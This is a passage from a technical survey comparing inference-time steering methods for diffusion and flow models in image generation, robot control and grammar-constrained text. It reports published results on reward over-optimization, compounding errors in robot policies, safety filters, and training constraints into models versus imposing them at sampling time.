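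*Noise optimization* generates a picture, computes how the reward would change with the noise used during sampling, adjusts the noise to raise the reward, and repeats. Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that this method, DNO, sometimes produces high-reward pictures that the pretrained model would never generate. They added a penalty that keeps the noise statistically plausible.

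Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *MIRA* that the penalty is not always enough. They ran DNO, with its penalty, for 50 rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was beauty, it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, the picture turned almost black and the white cat in the prompt disappeared. When the reward was a small file size, the picture became nearly blank. Darkness and file size are measured exactly, so those two failures came from rewarding the wrong thing, not from errors in a learned model.

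Zhai and colleagues' own method, MIRA, penalizes changes to the picture instead of the noise. Its penalty approximates the KL divergence between the pictures that the adjusted noise and the original noise can lead to. They compared each method's pictures with 900 ordinary pictures from the base model using CMMD, a distance that is lower when two sets of pictures are more alike. DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. With SDXL, a larger image model, and a reward that predicts human preference, people preferred MIRA's in only 56%, so the benefit of the penalty varies with the model and the reward.

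A gradient also has an advantage over selection, because it can reach good outputs that are too rare to turn up by chance. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and best-of-50 the same running time and asked GPT-4o which picture was better. MIRA won 80% of comparisons when the goal was a dark picture and 82% when it was a bright one. When the goal was beauty, it won only 53%, or about 24 of 45 prompts, which is about what random guessing would give.

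### Comparing methods at similar reward

A method that reaches a higher proxy reward often shows more damage because it steers harder. The fairest comparison is therefore between methods with about the same proxy reward, using measures that were not used in the steering.

*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports results that allow such a comparison. Kim, Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, then evaluated the pictures on GenEval and on CLIP score, which also measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Universal Guidance and DATE use gradients of the reward, while LiDAR and Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG) do not need them. LiDAR generates a set of quick samples in advance and steers towards those with high rewards. BoNG repeatedly finds the unfinished picture with the best preview and pulls the others towards it.

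| Method | ImageReward (used for steering) | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.478 |
| BoNG | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 |

Universal Guidance, DATE and LiDAR reached similar ImageReward scores, but on the other two measures, Universal Guidance's pictures were worse than unsteered ones and LiDAR's were better. DATE also uses gradients but didn't cause this damage, probably because it applies them to the numerical representation of the prompt instead of directly to the picture.

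Methods without gradients can have this problem too. On SDXL with 50 sampling steps, picking the best BoNG picture gave a higher ImageReward score than ordinary best-of-n with two, three and four candidates, but a lower GenEval score each time. The GenEval drops were at most 0.007 and may be due to chance.

### Resampling depends on its proposals

SMC resampling can exploit a flawed reward more than best-of-n can, because it selects repeatedly. With N particles, each round of resampling can make a kind of partial sample up to N times as common. Five rounds with eight particles could in principle make an output 32,768 times as likely, compared with eight times for best-of-8. If the proposals are ordinary denoising steps, each particle still moves only as the base model would move it. Guided proposals move particles differently, and with few particles the weights can only partly correct for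 the difference.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, tested this with DAS, their SMC sampler with guided proposals. They steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by a score for beauty and used ImageReward as a held-out check. When they applied the full reward from the first step, the held-out score was low even with 32 particles, and the samples strayed further from the model's ordinary samples. When they introduced the reward gradually, by tempering, four or eight particles were enough to score high on both measures. Without tempering, a strong early push can carry every particle to a region that the reward model overrates.

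In the same study, three gradient guidance methods kept the pictures diverse and the held-out scores close to the base model's, but they barely raised the reward they were steering by. This would be consistent with the damage from Universal Guidance and DNO if the damage depends on how strongly a method steers toward the reward. DNO repeats the whole sampling process 50 times, and Universal Guidance took 58 seconds to generate four pictures, compared with seven seconds for the unsteered model.

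DAS raised the reward without visible damage. The table gives results for steering by PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences. HPSv2 and ImageReward are held-out preference models, and diversity is the average perceptual difference between pictures.

| Model | PickScore (used for steering) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 0.662 |
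| With DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 0.568 |
| With DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 0.608 |

Kim, Kim and Park also varied the number of particles from 1 to 128. DAS outperformed both best-of-n and SMC without guided proposals or tempering, on PickScore and on the held-out HPSv2, and best-of-n gained little beyond a certain amount of computation. So more search doesn't always lead to hacking at practical amounts of computation. But PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained to predict human preferences between generated pictures, so they may overrate the same ones, and a held-out score can't reveal a flaw it shares with the score being optimized.

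## What happens when a robot acts on steered samples step after step?

Unlike an image model, which samples a picture once, a robot keeps sampling action chunks based on what it sees, so steering one chunk changes the input to every later one. Even a sampler that draws each chunk from exactly the right distribution can therefore produce the wrong behavior over a whole attempt.

### How small changes add up

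One cause is that the sampler doesn't look ahead. Suppose it sends the arm left of the wine glass in 75% of attempts and right in the rest, as the conditional distribution for the first chunk requires. Suppose also that the unsteered policy later swings back into the glass 50% of the time after starting left, but only 10% of the time after starting right. Among the unsteered policy's attempts in which the arm never touches the glass, about 63% start left. Chunk-by-chunk steering still starts left 75% of the time, because it blocks the later swings only when they come up. Token masking distorts text in the same way.

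The other, usually more serious, cause is that steering can move the arm into situations unlike those the demonstrators met. The network computes a distribution over chunks for any camera image, but the demonstrations only determine that distribution in situations similar to their own. Elsewhere, the distribution is an extrapolation, even if the steering has stopped. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) describes a downward spiral in which a small deviation leads to an unfamiliar state, the policy has not learned how to recover, and its next action makes the deviation worse. *PPGuide* (2026) likewise attributes failures in long tasks to subtle errors in individual chunks that grow into large drift.

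If a policy has a 1% chance per chunk of reaching a state it can't recover from, it will reach one in 39% of 50-chunk attempts. If steering raises the chance per chunk to 5%, that figure rises to 92%. Steering can do this while changing the distribution by only 0.04 nats of KL divergence per chunk, less than picking the better of two samples would.

How easily a policy recovers depends on its training data. Human demonstrations often include small mistakes and their corrections, while demonstrations from a numerical solver tend to include too few of either. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) therefore adds random disturbances while an expert controller stabilizes the system, so that the training data show how to return to the target.

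### Six ways to follow a person's input

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the resulting trade-off early on in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*. They let a person steer a trained policy by clicking on a point, sketching a path or pushing the robot's arm, and compared six sampling methods, one of which does not use the person's input.

Their first test used a diffusion policy trained on four million steps of collision-free movement through a maze. They drew sketches for 100 random starting positions, some of them straight through walls, and generated 32 paths for each sketch. The table gives the distance between the paths and the sketch, and the share of paths that hit a wall.

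| Method | Use of the sketch | Distance, closest path | Distance, average path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | Picks the closest of 32 ordinary paths | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | Moves the start onto the sketch, then samples as usual | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Biased initialization | Starts denoising from a noisy copy of the sketch | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
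| Guided diffusion | Adds the gradient of the distance at each denoising step | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | Takes four guided steps at each noise level | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Guided diffusion and biased initialization followed the sketch more closely but caused six times as many collisions. Stochastic sampling followed it most closely, without the extra collisions. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary guidance samples from something like the sum of the policy's distribution and the user's preference, when it should sample from their product. More precisely, adding the two gradients does correspond to a product at each noise level, but a single denoising step doesn't carry samples correctly from one level's product to the next. Stochastic sampling repeats the step at each level, a form of Langevin sampling that brings the samples closer to that level's product, but this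 takes four times as many runs of the network.

Wang and colleagues repeated the first three methods with a policy called ACT. ACT generated nearly the same path every time, so ranking 32 samples achieved nothing. Output perturbation raised collisions from 16% to 35% for ACT and from 1% to 2% for the diffusion policy, so the harm from a displaced start depends heavily on the policy.

The maze test scores planned paths, but in a second test, a real robot acted on its samples in a toy kitchen. It had learned there from 120 demonstrations to put a bowl in the microwave or the sink. The user watched the robot begin one skill and tried to switch it to another. An attempt failed if the robot fumbled the skill or chose one that was impossible at that point, such as putting the bowl into a closed microwave.

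| Method | Intended skill | Successful execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to switch skills, but only about a third of the switched attempts succeeded. This is the study's clearest evidence of compounding errors, because the policy samples as usual after the push and only the robot's position has changed. With stochastic sampling, 77% of the attempts at the intended skill succeeded. Guided diffusion barely changed the choice of skill because Wang and colleagues had to keep the guidance weak to avoid incoherent motions.

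A third test, in which a simulated robot stacked blocks, suggests that stopping guidance partway through denoising can prevent most failed executions. With guidance at every denoising step, the robot went for the intended block in 86% of trials but completed the pick or placement in only 15%. When the researchers switched guidance off for the second half of denoising, it went for the intended block in 83% of trials and completed the pick or placement in 84%. The early steps determine which block the arm moves towards, and the unguided later steps restore the straight motions of the training data, whereas full guidance produced curved motions that copied the user's sketch. Ranking ordinary samples never caused a failed execution, but the robot went for the intended block in only 33% of trials.

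### Swerving and braking

Many robots have a safety filter that changes commands after the policy has sampled them. A common kind uses a *control barrier function*, b, which measures how far the robot is from danger, such as the distance between its gripper and a person's hand. The filter replaces the policy's command with the closest command u that satisfies

rate of change of b under u ≥ −α b

With α = 2 per second and a gap of 10 centimeters, the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20 centimeters per second. If the hand approaches at 30 centimeters per second, the filter makes the arm back away at 10. The filter projects the arm's commands, and this takes the arm off its intended path.

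*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) proposes braking instead. Its filter, PACS, turns the whole chunk of actions into a path and plans a fast motion along it within the robot's limits. It checks a thousand times per second whether the robot could take its next small step and still stop on the same path before any forbidden contact. The check covers all the space that the robot and the person could reach in that time. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed.

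The filters were tested with diffusion policies on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved across the tabletop as an obstacle. The results table gives success rates from 100 attempts per task. The filter versions with braking allow contact only at very low energy.

| Filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct control of the gripper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
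| None, control through the joints | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, one action at a time | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Braking along the whole chunk (PACS) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

PACS scored 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary unfiltered policy. Braking caused no measurable part of this loss, because all the filters control the robot through its joints, and the same joint control without any filter scored 0.70. The researchers attribute the drop to small errors in translating gripper positions into joint positions. The control barrier function removed almost all of the policy's ability. Handling each action separately, instead of planning through the whole chunk, lowered PACS's average to 0.44.

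The results on a real arm were similar but less extreme. When a person reached for blocks among those the robot was sorting, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with PACS and 43% with the control barrier function. Plots of the gripper's path are the most direct evidence of distribution shift. The control barrier function often pushed the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations cover, and the policy then took several seconds to recover or failed. Across three tasks with people, the average success rate was 79% without a filter and 80% with PACS, but the unfiltered robots broke the safety rules in every attempt and in 56% of all time steps.

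PACS requires that the policy's inputs not include velocity. Without velocity, the inputs from a slowed robot still resemble the training data, because its camera images and joint angles look the same as at full speed. If the policy did observe velocity, an unusually slow arm could produce inputs unlike the training data. The requirement may be somewhat looser in practice, since the simulated policies received positions from the last two time steps, from which a network could work out velocity, and braking did no visible harm.

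Braking works because people and moving objects eventually get out of the way. The arm would stop in front of a wine glass and stay there until someone moved it. Handling stationary obstacles would require the policy to plan a different path, which Römer and colleagues leave to future work.

### Weighting candidates around obstacles

To go around an obstacle, a robot needs a different action chunk. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) treats finding one as sampling from a distribution tilted by a penalty. The penalty adds up how deeply points on the robot's body would enter the obstacle, which is enlarged by a small safety margin. The sampler uses Feynman-Kac correctors, which correct guidance by weighting and resampling candidate chunks. Comparing it with plain guidance shows the effect of the weights.

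The researchers also tested two other constrained samplers. CASF works only with flow models and bends the velocity field near an obstacle. JM2D samples a chunk together with the output of a trajectory optimizer and repairs the result at the end if it still violates the constraint.

The first two tasks in the table use diffusion policies. The next two use GR00T-N1.6 and the last four use π0.5, both large pretrained policies based on flow models. Each cell gives the collision rate and then the success rate, in percent. The collision rate is the share of attempts with a collision for the first four tasks and the share of time steps with a collision for the last four.

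| Task | Unsteered | Guidance | CASF | JM2D | BayesFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, cylinder | 30 / 96 | 2 / 96 | – | 2 / 96 | 0 / 96 |
| Transport, cylinder | 94 / 12 | 4 / 38 | – | 6 / 46 | 4 / 56 |
| Butter in basket, cylinder | 100 / 58 | 2 / 72 | 4 / 76 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 84 |
| Butter in basket, V shape | 48 / 42 | 43 / 72 | 44 / 69 | 25 / 75 | 14 / 75 |
| Pack two cans | 4.7 / 14 | 2.3 / 22 | 0.9 / 8 | 2.7 / 22 | 3.0 / 28 |
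| Sauce in bin | 20.2 / 8 | 19.1 / 8 | 18.0 / 8 | 19.0 / 13 | 17.9 / 16 |
| Hammers in left bin | 4.1 / 13 | 3.9 / 27 | 3.4 / 15 | 3.2 / 28 | 2.8 / 36 |
| Mugs off shelf | 1.1 / 0 | 7.7 / 2 | 4.2 / 1 | 7.1 / 6 | 9.9 / 10 |

In the Transport task, two arms pass a hammer between them, and the cylinder stands where they meet. Gradient methods often push the arms to opposite sides of it, which avoids a collision but makes the handoff impossible. Each arm's motion may look normal on its own, but the demonstrations never combine the two. Each BayesFP candidate contains the motion of both arms, so the sampler weights them together. Sirigiri and colleagues credit weighting the whole motion for the gain on this task.

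The percentages make the ranking look more certain than it is. In 50 attempts each at the Transport task, BayesFP succeeded 28 times, JM2D 23 times, plain guidance 19 times and the unsteered policy six times. The gap between BayesFP and JM2D could easily be due to chance, but the gap between BayesFP and the unsteered policy is very unlikely to be. The researchers also kept only the butter task from a set of ten similar tasks, because the obstacle made most of the others impossible.

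As the researchers ran it, BayesFP also isn't an exact sampler of the tilted distribution, even in principle. They apply the penalty at full strength from the first step, which requires starting from noise already tilted by the penalty, but they start from ordinary noise and don't correct for the difference. They also ignore the weights from the first and last 5% of sampling. Their error bound includes a term for such omissions, and that term doesn't shrink with more candidates. They used only four candidates for π0.5.

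Steering also takes time, and the scene can change before the robot acts. BayesFP slows π0.5 from about 30 runs per second to 15, mostly because the robot has to rebuild its map of the surroundings whenever it replans. In *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues argue that steering whole chunks of actions makes robots react too slowly to moving obstacles. They derive a correction for policies that generate and execute actions continuously, and report faster reactions than with chunks.

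### When no likely motion obeys the rule

BayesFP assumes *overlap*, meaning that some motions are both reasonably likely under the policy and low in penalty. Without overlap, Sirigiri and colleagues write, the weights carry little information, the method falls back to plain guidance, and the samples can leave the learned distribution. They call this unavoidable because no likely motion satisfies the constraint. That is true if the sampler must always return a motion, but a robot could also stop and wait for help.

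Two of their real-world tests, each with only 20 demonstrations, show the difference. In one, half the demonstrations placed a toy in the left mug and half in the right. Forbidding the left mug still allows half of what the policy learned, so overlap is ample. BayesFP raised the share of attempts that used the correct mug from 72% to 100%, and the success rate from 64% to 92%.

In the other experiment, a mug stood in the straight path between the toy and a saucer, and no demonstration showed the arm avoiding an obstacle. The unsteered robot hit the mug in 98% of attempts. BayesFP cut this to 6%, and the robot completed the task every time. So few of the learned motions avoided the mug that the steered robot probably had to leave the learned distribution, but this did no harm on a short task with an easy goal.

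Overlap can also disappear during an attempt. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) steers a diffusion policy with a separate network that predicts how the scene will look after the robot acts. The paper compares this guidance with best-of-n, which uses the same network to choose among ordinary samples. When the goal was to avoid certain behaviors, the robot performed them more often under best-of-n. Close to an object, the policy may sample only one behavior, leaving best-of-n no alternative to choose. A constraint of this kind has to act while the robot still has alternatives, and checking only the current chunk does not ensure that it will.

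Best-of-n also failed to improve on the unsteered policy in tasks with small loose cubes. Every chunk it chose was an ordinary sample, but Du and Song suggest that the chosen actions varied too much from one moment to the next for precise work. Staying within the distribution at each step therefore didn't produce coherent motion.

Gradient guidance can make rare behaviors common. Du and Song removed 99% of the switch-on demonstrations from the policy's training data, and DynaGuide still got the robot to turn on the switch in 40% of attempts. Conditioning should make a learned behavior more frequent, but the robot then spends more time in states with few demonstrations. In another test, they took a policy trained only to move cups and steered it towards a computer mouse. Steering doubled the number of times the robot touched the mouse, though it still chose the cup more often. The requested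 behavior was outside the learned distribution, and the information about the mouse came from the predicting network.

A planner that ignores the policy's distribution does much worse. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports tests of planners that searched for actions a learned world model predicted would reach a goal. Searching over actions directly cut success to between 3% and 8% with every model tested, because the planners found actions for which the predictions were wrong. When the planners searched over the policy's input noise instead, every candidate was still an output of the policy, and they did better than the unsteered policy for the two models whose policies already worked reasonably well.

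In an unfamiliar scene, the base distribution can be a poor guide even before steering begins. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write a reward function in code for each stage of a task. Its sampler combines gradients of this reward with resampling. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes instructions, VLS raised the average success rate of a version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8%. When a real robot had to handle a previously unseen mug, the score rose from 0 to 40%, with a correct grasp counting as half a success.

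Removing the gradients from VLS reduced its success rate to almost zero, while removing the resampling had a smaller effect. This fits the overlap condition, since few ordinary samples suit an unfamiliar scene. VLS also weakens its guidance as the reward improves. Guidance starts each stage at 50% of its maximum strength and falls to 27% if the reward doubles. Liu and colleagues want the policy to take over for fine movements, much as Wang and colleagues let it finish denoising without guidance.

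### What success and collision rates leave out

Nearly all of these studies measure how often the robot succeeds and how often it breaks a rule. A robot that always passed the glass on the left could score perfectly on both measures without matching how often its policy learned to pass on each side.

Success and collision rates can also move independently. A low collision rate can mean that the robot avoids obstacles well or that it gets little of the task done. Without steering, GR00T-N1.6 hit the cylinder in every attempt at the butter task but still succeeded in 58% of them. On the shelf task, BayesFP raised success from 0 to 10%, while collisions rose from 1.1% to 9.9% of time steps, probably because the unsteered robot seldom reached into the shelf, where there was more to hit. In the can-packing task, CASF had the fewest collisions but the lowest success rate, even counting the unsteered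 policy.

A physical test that plays no part in steering is more informative. In *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) steered a robot hand with instructions such as "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle", then used a physics simulator to test whether each grasp would hold. Each grasp is a single action, so errors can't compound, but an unnatural grasp is likely to slip. All the samplers in the table used 16 candidates, and each row adds one component to the row above.

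| Sampler | Touches the forbidden part | Stable and avoids the part |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| With guidance | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| With deterministic resampling | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| With noise between steps | 17.2% | 38.7% |

With guidance alone, the hand avoided the forbidden part more often but held the object less firmly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to samples leaving the learned distribution. Resampling favored candidates close to the object and restored stability. But without noise to separate the copies, only two to five of the 16 grasps were distinct, and violations rose. Adding noise kept all 16 distinct and brought violations back down. The complete method was still only slightly better than choosing the best of 16 ordinary samples. It touched the forbidden part in 6.9% of cases, compared with 7.7%, when every test case is weighted equally rather than every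 type of object and forbidden part.

The most direct way to test whether steering preserves the learned distribution would be rejection sampling over whole attempts. This means running the unsteered policy, keeping only the collision-free attempts, and comparing them with the steered robot's in path, timing and choice of route. It would take almost no extra work for the Can task, because about 35 of Sirigiri and colleagues' 50 unsteered attempts were collision-free and could be compared with BayesFP's attempts. For Transport, only three of the 50 were collision-free, so each reference attempt would require about 17 simulated ones.

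## Is it better to train a constraint in or to impose it at inference?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights. A developer who knows the constraint in advance can instead fine-tune the model to satisfy it without steering, which is how most assistants learn to refuse dangerous requests. In theory, the two approaches can produce exactly the same samples. In practice, they make different errors and require compute at different times, and steering keeps the constraint in the sampling code while training puts it in the weights.

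### The shared target

Exact steering and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both target the tilted distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains this for language models, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) explains it for diffusion models.

The match extends to unfinished samples. Reinforcement learning gives each one a *soft value*, V, which is the highest average reward, minus the penalty, that the model can still reach from there. With steering strength λ,

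V(x) = (1/λ) log h(x)

where h is the completion probability in its form for rewards. An ideal fine-tuned model therefore takes the same steps as an ideal steered one. Steering has to estimate h during sampling, while fine-tuning builds its effect into the weights.

Fine-tuning a diffusion model usually leaves the distribution of its starting noise unchanged, so reaching the tilted distribution also requires that noise to carry almost no information about the finished sample. Otherwise, some starting noise is more promising than the rest, and the model can't shift probability toward it.

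*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) observes that developers rarely use an aligned model as it is, and often apply an inference-time method such as best-of-n on top. If both stages use the same reward r and are exact, training with strength λ₁ and then steering with strength λ₂ gives a distribution proportional to p(x) exp((λ₁ + λ₂) r(x)). Two moderate strengths can therefore add up to one strong enough to cause reward hacking.

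### Continuing a motion already under way

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from robotics. A large robot policy needs a tenth of a second or more to compute an action chunk, while the robot carries out the previous one. By the time the new chunk is ready, the time for its first few commands has passed. Those commands have to match what the robot did, or the robot may jerk from one plan to another, such as from passing above an obstacle to passing below it. *Real-time chunking* imposes this match as a constraint.

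Black and colleagues first did this at inference, with gradient guidance. At each denoising step, the sampler compares the clean-sample estimate with the committed commands and pushes the new chunk towards them. They had to cap the strength of the push because sampling became unstable with the few denoising steps that robots use. Guiding the chunk towards only the committed commands matched them poorly and sometimes let the robot switch plans, so they added a weaker pull towards the rest of the old chunk, which fades for commands further in the future.

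*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved the constraint into training. For each training example, they pick a random delay d, give the network the first d commands without noise, and train it to denoise only the rest. The network learns the distribution of the remaining commands given the first d directly, much as a language model learns to continue a passage.

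For a fair comparison in simulation, both versions received 32 epochs of training, and the training-time version spent the last eight on the new task. Over 2,048 attempts per setting, training-time conditioning succeeded more often at delays of two commands or more, and its lead grew with the delay, up to the maximum tested of four. At delays of zero and one it did slightly worse, probably because the first commands in a chunk received less training.

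Training-time conditioning and inference-time guidance had similar success rates and speeds on real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso. Both finished faster than a robot that paused for each new chunk. Guidance had a higher average latency (135 milliseconds, versus 108 for training-time conditioning) because it has to differentiate through the network at every step.

Training was practical here because the developers knew the form of the constraint in advance and could get training examples by splitting any demonstration into a beginning and a continuation. Demonstrations recorded without a wine glass contain no ready-made examples of avoiding one. The trained version is also less flexible, because it handles only the delays it saw in training, up to 200 milliseconds on these robots, and can't use the weaker pull towards later commands.

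### Training a model for its constrained sampler

Some methods keep a correction in the sampler and train the network to work well with it. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, do this for projection. An ordinary flow model learns to make its clean-sample estimate match a real example. Theirs, CAFM, learns to make the *projected* estimate match:

loss = ‖P_C(x̂₀) − x₀‖²

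For a fixed allowed set, the allowed point with the lowest average squared error is the one nearest to the average clean sample, so a network with perfect ordinary estimates would already minimize this loss. CAFM's gains must therefore come from how an imperfect network distributes its errors. Errors that projection will remove do no harm, but the network can't restore the spread that projection loses by returning a single point.

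CAFM was tested with the same sampler as PCFM, which uses an ordinarily trained network, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. On four problems with physical equations, CAFM's error in the standard deviation of the solutions was 15% to 47% lower than PCFM's. Its error in the mean was lower on three problems and 47% higher on the fourth. On the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, an unconstrained model matched both the mean and the standard deviation better than CAFM did, but it broke the constraints.

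For wind fields, CAFM violated the constraint less than a tenth as much as PCFM, but the error in the variance rose from 0.417 to 0.473. Christopher and colleagues suggest that the network may avoid highly variable patterns because they make projection unstable. So training for a constraint can also narrow a distribution.

*Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different mismatch, between training and sampling. Fine-tuning methods often measure violations on real examples mixed with noise. When the noise is low, the network's estimates from these examples nearly always satisfy the constraint, so it learns little about correcting violations. During sampling, however, violations appear early and persist. The paper's method, IMCD, therefore runs the whole sampling process during training, measures the violation in the finished sample, and adjusts the network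 through every step. It also keeps training on real data to preserve fidelity. It doesn't penalize departures from the base model, because the base model itself breaks the constraint.

The test of IMCD used simulated films of ten balls bouncing in a box, where the balls must not overlap. MPGD is a guidance method that does not change the model's weights, while Adjoint Matching and DPOK fine-tune the model on a reward and penalize departures from the base model. Fidelity is a likelihood-based score, and higher is better. The largest movement between frames and the largest change in energy are in tenths of a unit.

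| Method | Frames with overlap | Fidelity | Largest movement | Largest energy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.8% | −21.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| MPGD, 50 steps | 0.0% | −27.0 | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| MPGD, 200 steps | 0.0% | – | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Adjoint Matching | 4.6% | −39.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| DPOK | 1.7% | −53.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| IMCD, 50 steps | 0.01% | −22.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Real simulation | 0.0% | – | 2.8 | 0.3 |

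With 50 steps, guidance kept the balls apart by making them jitter, while IMCD's motion stayed close to the base model's. But with 200 steps, guidance was as smooth as the base model and still prevented every overlap. IMCD runs both the original and the fine-tuned network at each step, so its 50 steps take roughly as much computation as 100 steps of guidance. Guidance was somewhat less smooth than IMCD at 100 steps and equally smooth at 150. So in this test, training mainly saved computation at inference.

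Adjoint Matching and DPOK had by far the lowest fidelity in the table, even though both penalize departures from the base model. In their samples, balls also changed direction well away from any wall or other ball.

IMCD had a clearer advantage in predicting traffic. At a motorway merge, the main vehicle left the road in 9.0% of the base model's predictions, 3.8% with guidance and 0.3% with IMCD. The distance between the two most different of six predictions fell from 2.75 to about 1.9 with both methods. Part of this drop is legitimate, since removing off-road paths reduces the spread. Rejection sampling could have shown how much. About 90% of the base model's predictions already keep the main vehicle on the road, so if only that vehicle has to comply, each accepted prediction would take about 1.1 draws. At a roundabout, IMCD again kept more vehicles on the road than guidance did, but their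 motion was jerkier.

### Training for a grammar

*GrammarRL* applies reinforcement learning to text that must follow a grammar. The model writes several legal answers to each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the grammar mask. The score combines how probable the answer is given the input with how well the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the answer. The second part penalizes answers that are fluent but uninformative. Training doesn't require people to supply correct answers.

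After training, the model decodes with token masking, taking the most probable legal token at each step. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained models with the same decoding. On Gloss, a task of translating English into written signs, training raised the smallest model's score from 0.342 to 0.570.

Spending more computation at inference sometimes worked better than training. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one. In finding names in text, the largest untrained model scored 0.857 with beam search, while the trained model scored 0.787 without it. In classifying scientific abstracts, importance sampling with ten candidates scored 0.442 and *GrammarRL* scored 0.400. The better approach depends on the task. The trained model is faster at inference, though, because beam search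 with three candidates generates about three times as much text.

These results show that training can find better answers within a grammar, but none of the scores measures how closely the outputs match the conditional distribution. *GrammarRL* is trained to improve its reconstruction score, which is a different target, and always choosing the most probable token discards the proportions in which different outputs should appear.

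### Running the trained network alone

CAFM, IMCD and *GrammarRL* still apply the constraint during sampling. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) tests whether a policy can do without that. Cao and Borrelli trained a policy to drive a simulated racing car by imitating an expert controller that was fast but left the track or turned the wrong way in 26% of episodes. After each training step on the expert's commands, they took up to eight further steps that moved the policy's commands towards the nearest ones a safety filter would accept. The final policy drove without the filter.

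| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Interleaving removed most violations without slowing the car. The benefit came through the data, because the car collects new situations as it trains and the expert then supplies the right command for each. When Cao and Borrelli retrained plain imitation from scratch on the data from an interleaved run, 3.6% of episodes had a violation, compared with 31% on data from a plain run. This fits the earlier evidence on compounding errors. Interleaving's convergence proof doesn't explain the drop in violations, because the policy didn't meet the proof's conditions.

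Filtering the expert's commands while it drove removed every violation in 120 episodes, at 5.219 seconds per lap. That count doesn't show that the filter is safer than the trained policy, since a policy that fails in 1% of episodes would have a 30% chance of completing 120 without a failure. The filter's advantage is that it checks every command against a model of the car. The theory behind interleaved training covers only the situations in the training data, so Cao and Borrelli still consider a filter a sensible fallback.

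### Over-optimization in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can exploit a flawed reward at least as badly as steering can. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for raising the beauty score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images on 40 animal prompts. DDPO and TDPO train the model with reinforcement learning, while DRaFT differentiates the reward through the sampling process. DAV and DAV-KL are the paper's own training methods. DAS is the SMC sampler with guidance and tempering, and it leaves the weights unchanged. None of the methods optimized ImageReward, and diversity is the average perceptual difference between images.

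| Method | Beauty score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS (steering) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

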